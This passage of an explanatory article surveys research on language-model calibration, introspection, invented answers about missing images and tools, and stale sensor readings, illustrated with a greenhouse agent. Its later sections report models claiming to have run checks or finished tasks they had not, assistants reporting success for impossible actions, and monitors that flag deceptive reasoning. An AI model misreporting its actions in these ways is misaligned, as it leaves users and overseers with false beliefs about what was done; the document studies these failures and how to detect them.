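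It is also unclear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of equal size trained on different data. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the second answered correctly. The second model averaged 48% on the questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on those that only the first did. The scores contain some information about the individual model, but much less than the name "I know" suggests.

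### Measuring calibration error

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, summarises calibration in one number. Kadavath and colleagues sort a model's predictions by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert y_i - x_i\rvert,$$

where $N$ is the number of groups (they use ten), $x_i$ is the average confidence in group $i$ and $y_i$ is the share of its predictions that came true. Suppose the greenhouse agent makes 100 morning forecasts that the temperature will be above 30 °C at noon, and they fall into five groups of 20:

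| Stated confidence | Came true | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 of 20 | 50% | 5 points |
| 65% | 12 of 20 | 60% | 5 points |
| 75% | 14 of 20 | 70% | 5 points |
| 85% | 14 of 20 | 70% | 15 points |
| 95% | 16 of 20 | 80% | 15 points |

The gaps add up to 45 points, so the ECE is 45/5 = 9 points, or 0.09. The agent looks overconfident, especially when it is most sure. But with only 20 forecasts in each group, even a perfectly calibrated agent would average an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

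Good calibration does not make forecasts useful, as the agent that forecast 80% every day showed. In this example, 66 of the 100 forecasts came true, so an agent that wrote "66%" every morning would have an ECE of zero. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the average of $(p_i - c_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is the confidence in one prediction and $c_i$ is 1 if it came true and 0 if not. The agent in this example scores about 0.22, roughly the same as the one that always wrote "66%", because its overconfidence cancels the benefit of telling the days apart. An agent that took an accurate reading at noon would score close to zero.

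### Features for known and unknown names

Probes show that a model's activations contain information about whether it can answer a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of that information in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is useful to researchers if it is active on a recognisable kind of input.

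They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group but not the other. The best features worked for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same two features separated the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

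To test whether these features influence the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's activations as it ran. They replaced the activation vector $x$ with $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction of a feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, it declined to answer almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature.

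The unknown feature appears to work partly by weakening the model's attention to the name, which the model needs to retrieve facts about the person. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any training as an assistant, so later training probably used an existing mechanism to teach the model to decline. The causal evidence is fairly strong, but the interventions were about twice as large as the model's ordinary activations, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

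The features respond to a name, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. In this experiment, a player is labelled as known once the model gets two facts right, even if it gets the birthplace wrong. A model could therefore recognise a famous name and invent facts it doesn't know instead of declining to answer. For example, a model has probably seen the name of the Palm House, a famous greenhouse at Kew Gardens, many times in training. That familiarity could make it more willing to state the temperature inside, though it has no more access to that temperature than to the temperature of a greenhouse whose name it has never seen.

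### Can models report their internal states?

An agent has to turn such internal signals into words to tell the grower "I don't know." In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their own activations. A model can write plausible sentences about its inner workings without any access to them, so Lindsey added the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations and checked whether its report changed accordingly. In some settings, models detected the addition and named the concept correctly.

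Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the added concept in about 20% of trials, and less advanced models did much worse, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms. They found that detection was strongest when the model was acting as a trained assistant, and concluded that the ability comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey told Transformer that the ability had "emerged without training", which is compatible with their conclusion if he meant that nobody had trained the models for this particular task.

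With a detection rate this low, a positive report is much more informative than no report. Suppose a model detects 20% of added concepts and never raises a false alarm, and half of the trials contain an added concept. A concept is then certainly present whenever the model reports one, but when it reports nothing, the probability falls only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. By analogy, if an agent mentions no doubt, that would be weak evidence that its activations contain none. These experiments also test reports of artificial changes to activations, so they do not show how well a model can report that it lacks a fact.

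### Why a calibrated text generator makes things up

One kind of calibration makes a model invent facts rather than preventing it from doing so. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model whose output matches the frequencies of real text must produce some false claims, even if its training data contain no errors.

Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. It assumes that the world does not change and that the training documents are independent samples of the same kind of text, each with at most one such fact. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt, that false claims of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the claims absent from training are all equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in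 real text.

A model is calibrated in this sense if, among the claims it writes with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model writes a false claim, and $n$ is the number of training documents. $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by $n$. $\mathrm{Mis}$ is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1, and $|F|/|H|$ is the ratio of true claims to false ones.

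Suppose a million documents contain 500,000 facts that appear exactly once, and there are a million false claims for every true one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.49, so at least 49% of its output would be false. If every fact appeared at least twice, $\widehat{MF}$ would be zero and the theorem would not require any false claims.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a standard estimate of how often the next document will contain a fact absent from that data. A model that matches the frequencies of real text must make unseen claims about that often. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false.

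Because of its assumptions, the theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that many documents repeat. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound also requires unseen claims to be equally common on average. Otherwise, the error term grows with the number of documents until the bound no longer rules anything out.

Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make false claims inevitable. A system that writes "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise need an unseen fact makes no false claims of this kind. In the example, $g(H)$ would then be zero, and the inequality would force $\mathrm{Mis}$ to be at least 0.49. The system would be badly miscalibrated as an imitation of its training documents, where "I don't know" rarely appears in place of a fact. This would not matter to the grower, because the confidence the system states when it does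 answer could still match its accuracy. However, developers can lose this advantage if they use scoring rules that reward guessing.

Post-training makes models less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show a larger calibration error after reinforcement learning. They consider this consistent with their theory, although the exam measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

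They also see no statistical reason for a model to invent things about a text it has been given, because a system can compare each claim with the text and discard those that fail. In the earlier case, GPT-4o could therefore have avoided citing "historical data" it had never received, since the data was visibly missing from the input.

### What agents say they need and what they call

Confidence is useful to an agent for deciding when to call a tool. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this decision in 18 models with the KAPRO framework. They gave each model 1,076 tasks under two conditions. In the "knowing" condition, the model could not carry out the task and had to list the tools it would need. In the "acting" condition, the model worked on the task normally, and they recorded which tools it called.

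They scored each list by dividing the number of tools it shared with the correct list by the number of tools that appeared on either list. If a task requires only the thermometer and the model names the thermometer and a weather service, its list scores 1/2. In 310 "external" tasks, the model needed tools for everything, for instance because the task depended on live data. In 398 "internal" tasks, such as translation, it needed none, so naming or calling any tool scored zero. The other 368 tasks were a mixture of the two. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for six of the models.

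| Model | External: knowing | External: acting | Internal: knowing | Internal: acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.2 | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 98.4 | 96.2 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.6 | 97.1 | 32.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 98.7 | 57.3 | 8.0 | 45.5 |

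On external tasks, every model could name the tools it needed, but some then failed to use them. Qwen3-235B without reasoning listed the right tools and then acted wrongly in 44% of these tasks, compared with 4% for the version that reasons in writing before it acts. In the greenhouse, this failure would be an agent that lists the thermometer as a tool it needs and then opens the vent without using it.

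The near-perfect scores for knowing when tools are needed are weak evidence that a model knows its limits, because a model that lists tools for almost every task would also score well. Qwen3-235B without reasoning, for example, also listed tools for 92% of the internal tasks, which required none. GPT-5 was the only model to do well on both kinds of task, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that its results may be biased because they used GPT-5 to produce the reference solutions.

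Reasoning also does not always make a model act on its own judgement. In 42% of the internal tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning correctly stated that it needed no tool and then called one anyway. An unnecessary thermometer reading does little harm, but some of Li and colleagues' external tools send messages or change records. Ordinary success rates do not reveal these unnecessary calls. Qwen3-Max completed 96% of the internal tasks but called at least one tool in 81% of them.

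KAPRO does not measure calibration, because the models listed tools without giving probabilities. But it covers models as recent as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, whereas the detailed calibration results from Kadavath and colleagues come from much smaller 2022 models.

### Confidence about the present

One of Kadavath and colleagues' experiments comes close to comparing a model with and without a reading. They asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its P(IK), the probability it assigned to knowing the answer, was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had trained the model only on questions without articles. The score therefore responded to an observation in the context as well as to what the model had memorised.

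Kadavath and colleagues added hints to mathematics problems, and some of the hints led to the wrong answer. These wrong hints also raised P(IK), though less than good hints did. A greenhouse agent could likewise become more confident when it receives a misleading reading of 34 °C from a probe in the sun.

If the context contains no temperature reading, the limit from the previous section applies to confidence as well. All four measures depend only on the model's weights and context. If the context would be the same on a hot day and a cool one, then so would the token probabilities, the probe's output, and the chance of the model writing any given percentage. Asking a hundred times doesn't help, because even if every answer is "31 °C", the agreement only shows which temperature the model treats as typical.

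The temperature that harms tomato flowers, by contrast, has not changed since training, so a model's consistent answers about it are some evidence that its weights contain that fact. Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only facts that stay true, because it assumes that the world does not change.

Training can still teach a model how often greenhouses are hot. As with the morning forecasts, a percentage learned this way can be well calibrated over a summer even if it is the same on afternoons when the vent should open and afternoons when it should stay shut.

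A model can also learn which questions need a current reading, because the kinds of question that need one do not change from day to day. Ferrando and colleagues counted the reply "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information" as declining to answer. An agent with a working thermometer would be wrong to reply this way when asked the temperature. It should recognise that it lacks a current reading and call the thermometer.

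## Missing inputs and the answers models invent for them

A missing image ought to be the easiest missing input to notice. Suppose the grower asks the greenhouse agent, "What is wrong with the tomato leaf in this photo?", and the upload fails. The model's context then contains a question about a photo but no photo, so the model has enough information to reply that it cannot see one.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on questions like this. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about absent images, in 20 categories that include chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers added only one instruction, "Answer based on the image", and only to questions that also made sense without an image. On average, the models confidently described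 visual details more than 60% of the time. The paper calls such a description a *mirage*.

The models' invented answers were specific. When the researchers asked for the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with a textbook description of the cells. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds a wrong detail to an input it received. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself and reasons from it. That reasoning can be sound, so a reader who checks only the reasoning won't find the problem.

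GPT-5 judged the responses, and the researchers counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. A response that invented a fracture and added "but I'm not certain" would not count. The 60% therefore includes only unqualified inventions, and the rate for all inventions could be higher.

### Prompts that imply an image

The rate rose when the researchers added a type of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is data, and the models answered as if there were, although it could also have prompted them to look for the data.

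Asadi and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the companies' consumer apps, where the models reported the missing image more often than they did through the developer APIs. This advantage disappeared when the researchers put "Number of attachments: 1" before the question. A harness could easily produce such a line by counting the attachments before one fails to load. The greenhouse agent would then have a false observation ("one photo attached") as well as a missing photo, and it would be harder to blame the model for relying on that observation.

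The researchers used the same false line to find out what a model invents. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a tissue slide, 200 times each, though none of them existed. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases taken together were more common than either. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

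These results are a reason not to rely on a model to assume the most ordinary case when an input is missing. One explanation may be that texts about medical images mostly concern sick people. By the same reasoning, an agent whose instructions mention overheating might be more likely to invent a reading of 34 °C than one of 22 °C, although the study did not include thermometer readings.

### Right answers without the image

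Some invented answers were correct. Asadi and colleagues took six benchmarks of image and video understanding, removed the visual material, and gave the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model and benchmark they computed

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

The models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for single benchmarks ran from 60% to 99%.

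These scores include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so guessing gets about half of them right. If a model scores 70% with the images, guessing alone would give it a mirage score of 71%. MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images with five options each, is more informative because chance is only 20%. Using only the wording, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of its 1,042 questions correctly, or 44%, which is far above chance. It scored 61.5% with the images.

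The average may also be too high for some models. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered only 335 (32%) of the MicroVQA questions without images, and 68.8% with them. Its mirage score is therefore 47%, and the images added more to its accuracy than it achieved without them. Asadi and colleagues state that the opposite held for every pair of model and benchmark. Unless the counts come from a separate run, this result contradicts their statement.

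Accuracy above chance without the images is consistent with the rule that an agent cannot separate two states that look the same to it, because the questions themselves differ. Somebody wrote them after looking at the images, and the choice of topic, wording and wrong options can reveal the answer. To show how much, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it outperformed the large image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

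The text-only model can't read X-rays, so its success depends on clues in questions written by someone who knew the answer. A question that a doctor asks before looking at the image contains far fewer clues. "Is it above 30 °C?" contains none, because its wording is the same on hot and cool days.

The researchers then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either of the two Gemini models had answered correctly without images. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 was right 15.4% of the time with the images, down from 61.5% on the full set.

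The filter is crude, since three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate about half of the questions (the chance that all three miss is 0.8³, or 51%). But 15.4% is below even the 20% expected from guessing. This may be because GPT-5.1 often gave the same answer with the image as without it. The filter keeps only questions the model got wrong from the text alone, so repeating those answers would put its score below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the scores as absolute measures of ability, which seems right, but the result is hard to reconcile with a model that always uses the image it has.

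### Telling the model that the image is missing

In a further test, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to take its best guess. On all three benchmarks they tried, the model was less accurate than when it got the same questions without the image and wasn't told the image was missing. In MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better when it wasn't told in 23 subjects and worse in five.

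Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When it guesses openly, it reasons cautiously from what the question states, for instance by ruling out implausible options. When nobody mentions that the image is missing, it answers as though it had one, drawing on associations that it would not use in an open guess. They call this account inferential.

A simpler explanation is that benchmark questions circulate on the internet, and a model that has seen many of them may reproduce the patterns best when the prompt looks like the originals. An extra sentence about a removed image makes the prompt look different. In line with this, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark. Both explanations could be true, and a test on one model can't separate them.

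Either way, developers who try to find questions that need no image by asking a model to guess will miss some of them. The result also matters for agents, because GPT-5.1 often did not mention that the image was missing, but its answers changed when a sentence told it so. If the thermometer returns nothing, a harness that writes "no reading available" into the context tells the model explicitly, while one that leaves a blank relies on the model to notice.

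### Signals of absence inside the model

A model that describes an image it never received might have no internal trace of the absence, or it might have one that doesn't affect its answer. Researchers have looked for such traces, but so far mostly in cases where an image is present and something else is missing.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, tested LLaVA-v1.5, an early open model that reads images. In one example, they showed it a dog lying in a meadow and asked whether the dog was lying on a bed. The model answered 95% of questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 48% when it was no. On open questions such as "What is the dog lying on?", it was right 89% of the time. The model could usually identify what was in the image, but questions that mentioned something absent often misled it.

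They then looked for neurons, single units in the network, that react differently to a word depending on whether the image shows the thing it names. For each neuron they sorted its activations into bins and computed

$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\, q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of activations in bin $k$ for words that the image supports and $q_k$ is the share for words that it doesn't. A neuron that treats both kinds of word alike has $S = 0$, and one whose two sets of activations never overlap has $S = 1$. The high-scoring neurons were most common in the middle layers. They reacted to absence whatever the word was, so "woman" and "boy" produced similar activations when neither was in the picture.

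Kim and colleagues tested the effect of these neurons by changing 900 of them, about 0.25% of the total. Setting their activations to zero lowered accuracy on the "no" questions from 48% to 41.5%, and doubling them raised it to 50.5%. The same changes to randomly chosen neurons moved accuracy by half a point or less.

This is causal evidence that the network uses a signal for missing input. It is less clear whether the signal is present when the answer doesn't reflect it, because Kim and colleagues identified the neurons from questions the model had answered correctly. The small gain from doubling suggests that the signal was present but too weak in at least a few of the failures.

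Newer and larger models make a related mistake. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part, such as a basin's drain hole, from 118 photographs and asked ten models whether the part was visible. The models were right at least 93% of the time on the original photographs. On the edited ones, accuracy ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly erred by calling the part "hard to see", a milder error than calling it clearly visible, as Qwen 3.5 Flash did in more than half of the cases.

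Guo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report from an object detector that had found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only to 58% when it received the report before its first answer. The set is small, and its makers offer it as a diagnostic test rather than a ranking. Still, the result suggests that a model's expectation of what belongs in a scene can persist despite contrary evidence from both the image and a tool.

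### Ignoring an image that is present

The results on filtered benchmarks raised the possibility that a model could answer from the text alone even when it has the image. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model did this. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect it in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

They generated an answer to each question with the image and another without it. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like", reasoning that the image had made little difference. If the model replied that it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled the answer given with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out unclear cases. To keep a probe from just learning which topics go with which label, they used another model to rephrase each question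 four times, then kept pairs of phrasings that asked the same question about the same image but received different labels.

A linear probe, trained on such pairs using activations from the run with the image, told the two kinds apart up to 75% of the time in Ovis and 72% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the text of the answers did worse, though on some benchmarks the margin was narrow, such as 58% against 55% for Qwen on MMMU-Pro.

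Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and it reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on the radiology questions. But the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the answers from those same two runs, so a probe with information from both may be detecting little more than whether the model declined to answer without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues think that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model relies on the wording and leaves the image out of account. In the other, it forms an internal representation of visual content that isn't there, as though it had received a false picture. To estimate how much a model can get from the wording, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after the question $Q$ with its probability after an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$, such as "What is the answer?":

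$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset).$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the wording of those questions made the right answer much more probable. On the radiology questions it was −0.41, so the wording made the right answer less probable. Yet Ovis also gave mirage-like answers to radiology questions, and the probes detected these more easily than those on the other benchmarks. Since the wording can hardly support these answers, the researchers suspect that Ovis invented a picture.

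They themselves call this a hypothesis. The labels are heuristic, the evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet changed the activations to see whether the mirages stop. If the hypothesis is correct, removing clues from the questions would fix only one of the two problems. For the greenhouse, the result suggests that an agent with a current picture of the tomato plants could still describe the plants it expects instead of the ones in the picture.

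### Predicting what a missing input would change

A grower could also ask the agent whether it has enough information. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether ten models can answer that question. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are considerably newer than those in the Mirage study.

In one task, researchers gave a model either a film's plot summary or its poster and asked it to name the film's genres. The model also predicted what it would answer if it had both inputs, and declared its evidence sufficient or insufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and recorded its answer. They compared the model's prediction with this later answer, so the test does not depend on whether the genres are right.

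| Task | The two inputs | Median share of answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary and poster | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow in a network | The same problem as text and as an image | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 28.7% |
| Even and odd functions | The same function as text and as an image | 7.4% |

The models predicted far fewer changes than occurred. The median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on every task. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. Models were often right when they said their evidence was insufficient, but they rarely said so. In many cases, a model called its evidence sufficient and then changed its answer when it got the rest.

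Javadov and colleagues' 70% for films is partly due to a strict rule that counts adding a single genre to the list as a new answer. Their prompts also told the models to expect to repeat their current answer if the other input would add nothing, which could discourage predictions of change. When they removed this hint for two of the models, the median predicted rate for films rose from 10% to 32%. The gap shrank under the alternative wordings they tried, but most of it remained.

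The two mathematical tasks show a different failure. The text and image contained the same information, so a model could reasonably predict that its answers would not change. They changed anyway because it read the two versions differently. Similarly, a greenhouse agent could correctly judge that a second thermometer would add no information and predict that its decision would stay the same, but then change its decision after reading it.

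Models were also wrong about inputs they did have. After answering with both the summary and the poster, they claimed in 49% of cases that the summary alone would have led to the same answer but the poster alone would not have. This was true in 26%. An agent's statement that it has enough information is therefore weak evidence that it does, even when someone has asked it to consider what is missing.

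### Tools that lack a part

A missing tool can leave an agent in the same position as a missing photo. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests a simulated car assistant, with a language model playing the driver. The assistant has 58 tools for things like navigation, climate, charging and email. It must follow 19 policies, one of which requires it to ask for confirmation before sending an email.

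Of the 240 tasks, 100 are ordinary requests that the assistant can carry out. Another 50 are ambiguous, and the assistant has to settle the ambiguity by looking up the driver's preferences or, if that fails, by asking. For the other 90, Kirmayr and colleagues removed something that the task requires. Suppose the driver wants to go to Paris by the fastest route:

| What they removed | What the assistant meets |
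|---|---|
| A tool | There is no tool for finding routes |
| A parameter | The route tool exists but does not accept a destination |
| A result | The route tool runs but returns "unknown" in place of the routes |

Earlier benchmarks had withheld whole tools, but Kirmayr and colleagues found none that also removed parameters or results. In the greenhouse example, the agent could have no thermometer, a thermometer tool that reads the outside air but has no parameter for selecting the inside, or a thermometer that returns an empty value. The last two cases are harder to notice because the agent appears to have a suitable tool.

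To pass one of these 90 tasks, the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver asked, and it must not break a policy or make an invalid tool call. The simulated driver is told what is missing and judges whether the assistant admitted it. Every model attempted every task three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed, for a selection of the models.

| Model | Ordinary: all three attempts | Part removed: at least one attempt | Part removed: all three attempts | Ambiguous: all three attempts |
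|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80 | 71 | 48 | 46 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 66 | 82 | 60 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 61 | 81 | 57 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 71 | 34 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57 | 45 | 31 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 45 | 62 | 27 | 22 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly the best at ordinary tasks but fell behind GPT-5 when a part was missing, so skill with tools does not guarantee that a model will notice when a tool can't do the job. xLAM-2-32B, a model trained specifically to call tools, is a more extreme case. It consistently passed 26% of the ordinary tasks but only 11% of those with a part removed.

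GPT-5 passed 74% of single attempts at the tasks with a missing part. If its failures were spread randomly across the tasks, it would pass all three attempts on about 0.74³, or 41%, of them. It passed all three on 60%, so its failures must cluster on particular tasks. It failed all three attempts on 18% of the tasks, and repeating the request would not help much with those.

Kirmayr and colleagues checked five runs of GPT-5 by hand and found that the simulated driver alone caused failures on eight of the 90 tasks. These errors could lower a consistency score by up to nine points, but they do not account for a 40% failure rate.

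The failure analysis covered tasks with mixed or poor results over five attempts. In about 40% of its failures on tasks with a missing part, GPT-4.1 reported success for an action it had no means of carrying out. GPT-5 did this less often. In about 70% of its failures, it didn't mention that it couldn't complete some secondary step, such as a weather check that the policies require.

This is close to the greenhouse problem. One policy requires the assistant to check the weather before it opens the sunroof. If the weather tool is gone and the assistant opens the sunroof without saying that it couldn't check, the driver will assume that it did. The assistant hasn't explicitly lied, but the driver has the same false belief as if it had.

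### Invented checks

Some models go further and claim to have run a check that they never ran. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, acknowledges that o3, GPT-5's predecessor, sometimes made false claims about what it had done or said it had finished tasks that it hadn't.

An invented check does more damage than an invented fact. If the greenhouse agent writes "it is probably above 30 °C", the grower can ask how it knows, but if it writes "I have checked the thermometer, and it is above 30 °C", it has already given a false answer to that question.

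OpenAI compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in three situations where such claims are likely. In the first, OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. In the second, the model had to answer questions by browsing, but its browsing tools were disabled or returned errors. The third was a set of programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not get around, such as a lack of network access. The table shows how often OpenAI classified a response as deceptive.

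| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Programming task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

These large improvements show that language models don't inevitably behave this way. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same three kinds of situation, rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete the task. On AbstentionBench, which has more varied questions, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose only from 44% to 53%. Some of what GPT-5 learned may therefore be specific to removed images and broken tools.

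The 9% also appears to conflict with the results of Asadi and colleagues, who included GPT-5 among the models with an average mirage rate above 60%, but differences between the tests could explain this. OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning version answering questions about charts. Asadi and colleagues also tested versions with little or no reasoning, and Phantom-0 covers 20 kinds of image. The two groups also counted different things, because a response can fail to mention the missing image without meeting OpenAI's standard for deception. A low rate on one test is therefore not a reason to expect a low rate on the other.

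OpenAI uses "deception" to mean that a response misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not there was an intention to mislead. If o3 answers a question about a missing chart and nothing in its reasoning indicates that the chart is missing, it seems more natural to call the answer a mistake. A model that cites a web page after receiving an error from its browser is a clearer case of deception, because the error is in its context. The difference hardly matters to the person who relies on the answer, but it matters to a developer because the second kind of failure leaves traces that a monitor can look for.

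OpenAI used such a monitor on a large sample of real conversations. It read the models' written reasoning and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In a separate test on labelled conversations, 81% of its flags were correct and it detected 84% of the deceptive cases. The flagged behaviour ranged from minor to serious, so the 2.1% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 invents checks, but it does show that problems of this type also occur outside tests designed to provoke them.

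For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI again tested the deceptive behaviours from the GPT-5 report and added two it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking. In one, the model used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. The tool call was real, so a log would record it but would not show whether it had any bearing on the answer.

A log is more useful for catching a claimed check that never took place, because it does not depend on what the model writes. If the agent reports at two o'clock that it has just checked the thermometer, but the log shows no call since eleven, the report is false whatever the temperature is.

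## Readings that are out of date, wrong or in conflict

A log can show that an agent read the greenhouse thermometer at eleven o'clock, but not that the greenhouse is still as warm at two. The thermometer may also have been wrong at eleven, or another source may contradict it. In each case, the agent has reason not to rely on the reading alone.

### How quickly a reading loses its value

Suppose the greenhouse crosses 30 °C at random moments, on average once in two hours, and does so at the same rate in either direction. The rate is then $\lambda = 0.5$ crossings per hour. A correct reading of "above 30 °C" still holds after $t$ hours if the temperature has crossed the threshold an even number of times since, because every second crossing undoes the one before. If the crossings are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ of them is $e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^k/k!$. Adding up the even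 values of $k$ gives

$$P(\text{still holds}) = e^{-\lambda t}\left(1 + \frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2!} + \frac{(\lambda t)^4}{4!} + \cdots\right) = \frac{1 + e^{-2\lambda t}}{2}.$$

| Age of the reading | Probability that it still holds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 68% |
| 2 hours | 57% |
| 5 hours | 50% |

Whether an 80% probability is enough to open the vent depends on how harmful each mistake would be. After five hours, the reading is no more useful than a coin toss for judging whether the greenhouse is hot. An agent should still not conclude from an old reading of 31.4 °C that the greenhouse has cooled, because a reading never becomes evidence for the opposite as it ages. The probability settles at 50% here because hot and cool spells last equally long on average. In the earlier example, where the rates were unequal, the probability moved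 towards two-thirds.

If the thermometer is imperfect, the agent starts with a lower probability. A probability of $b$ just after the reading becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} + (b - \tfrac{1}{2})e^{-2\lambda t}$ after time $t$, so the 90% that the agent reached earlier with one reading falls to 74% after half an hour.

To apply the formula, the agent needs the age of the reading, which a timestamp gives, and the rate at which the fact changes, which varies from fact to fact. If the greenhouse crossed 30 °C only once a day on average, a reading half an hour old would have a 98% chance of still holding.

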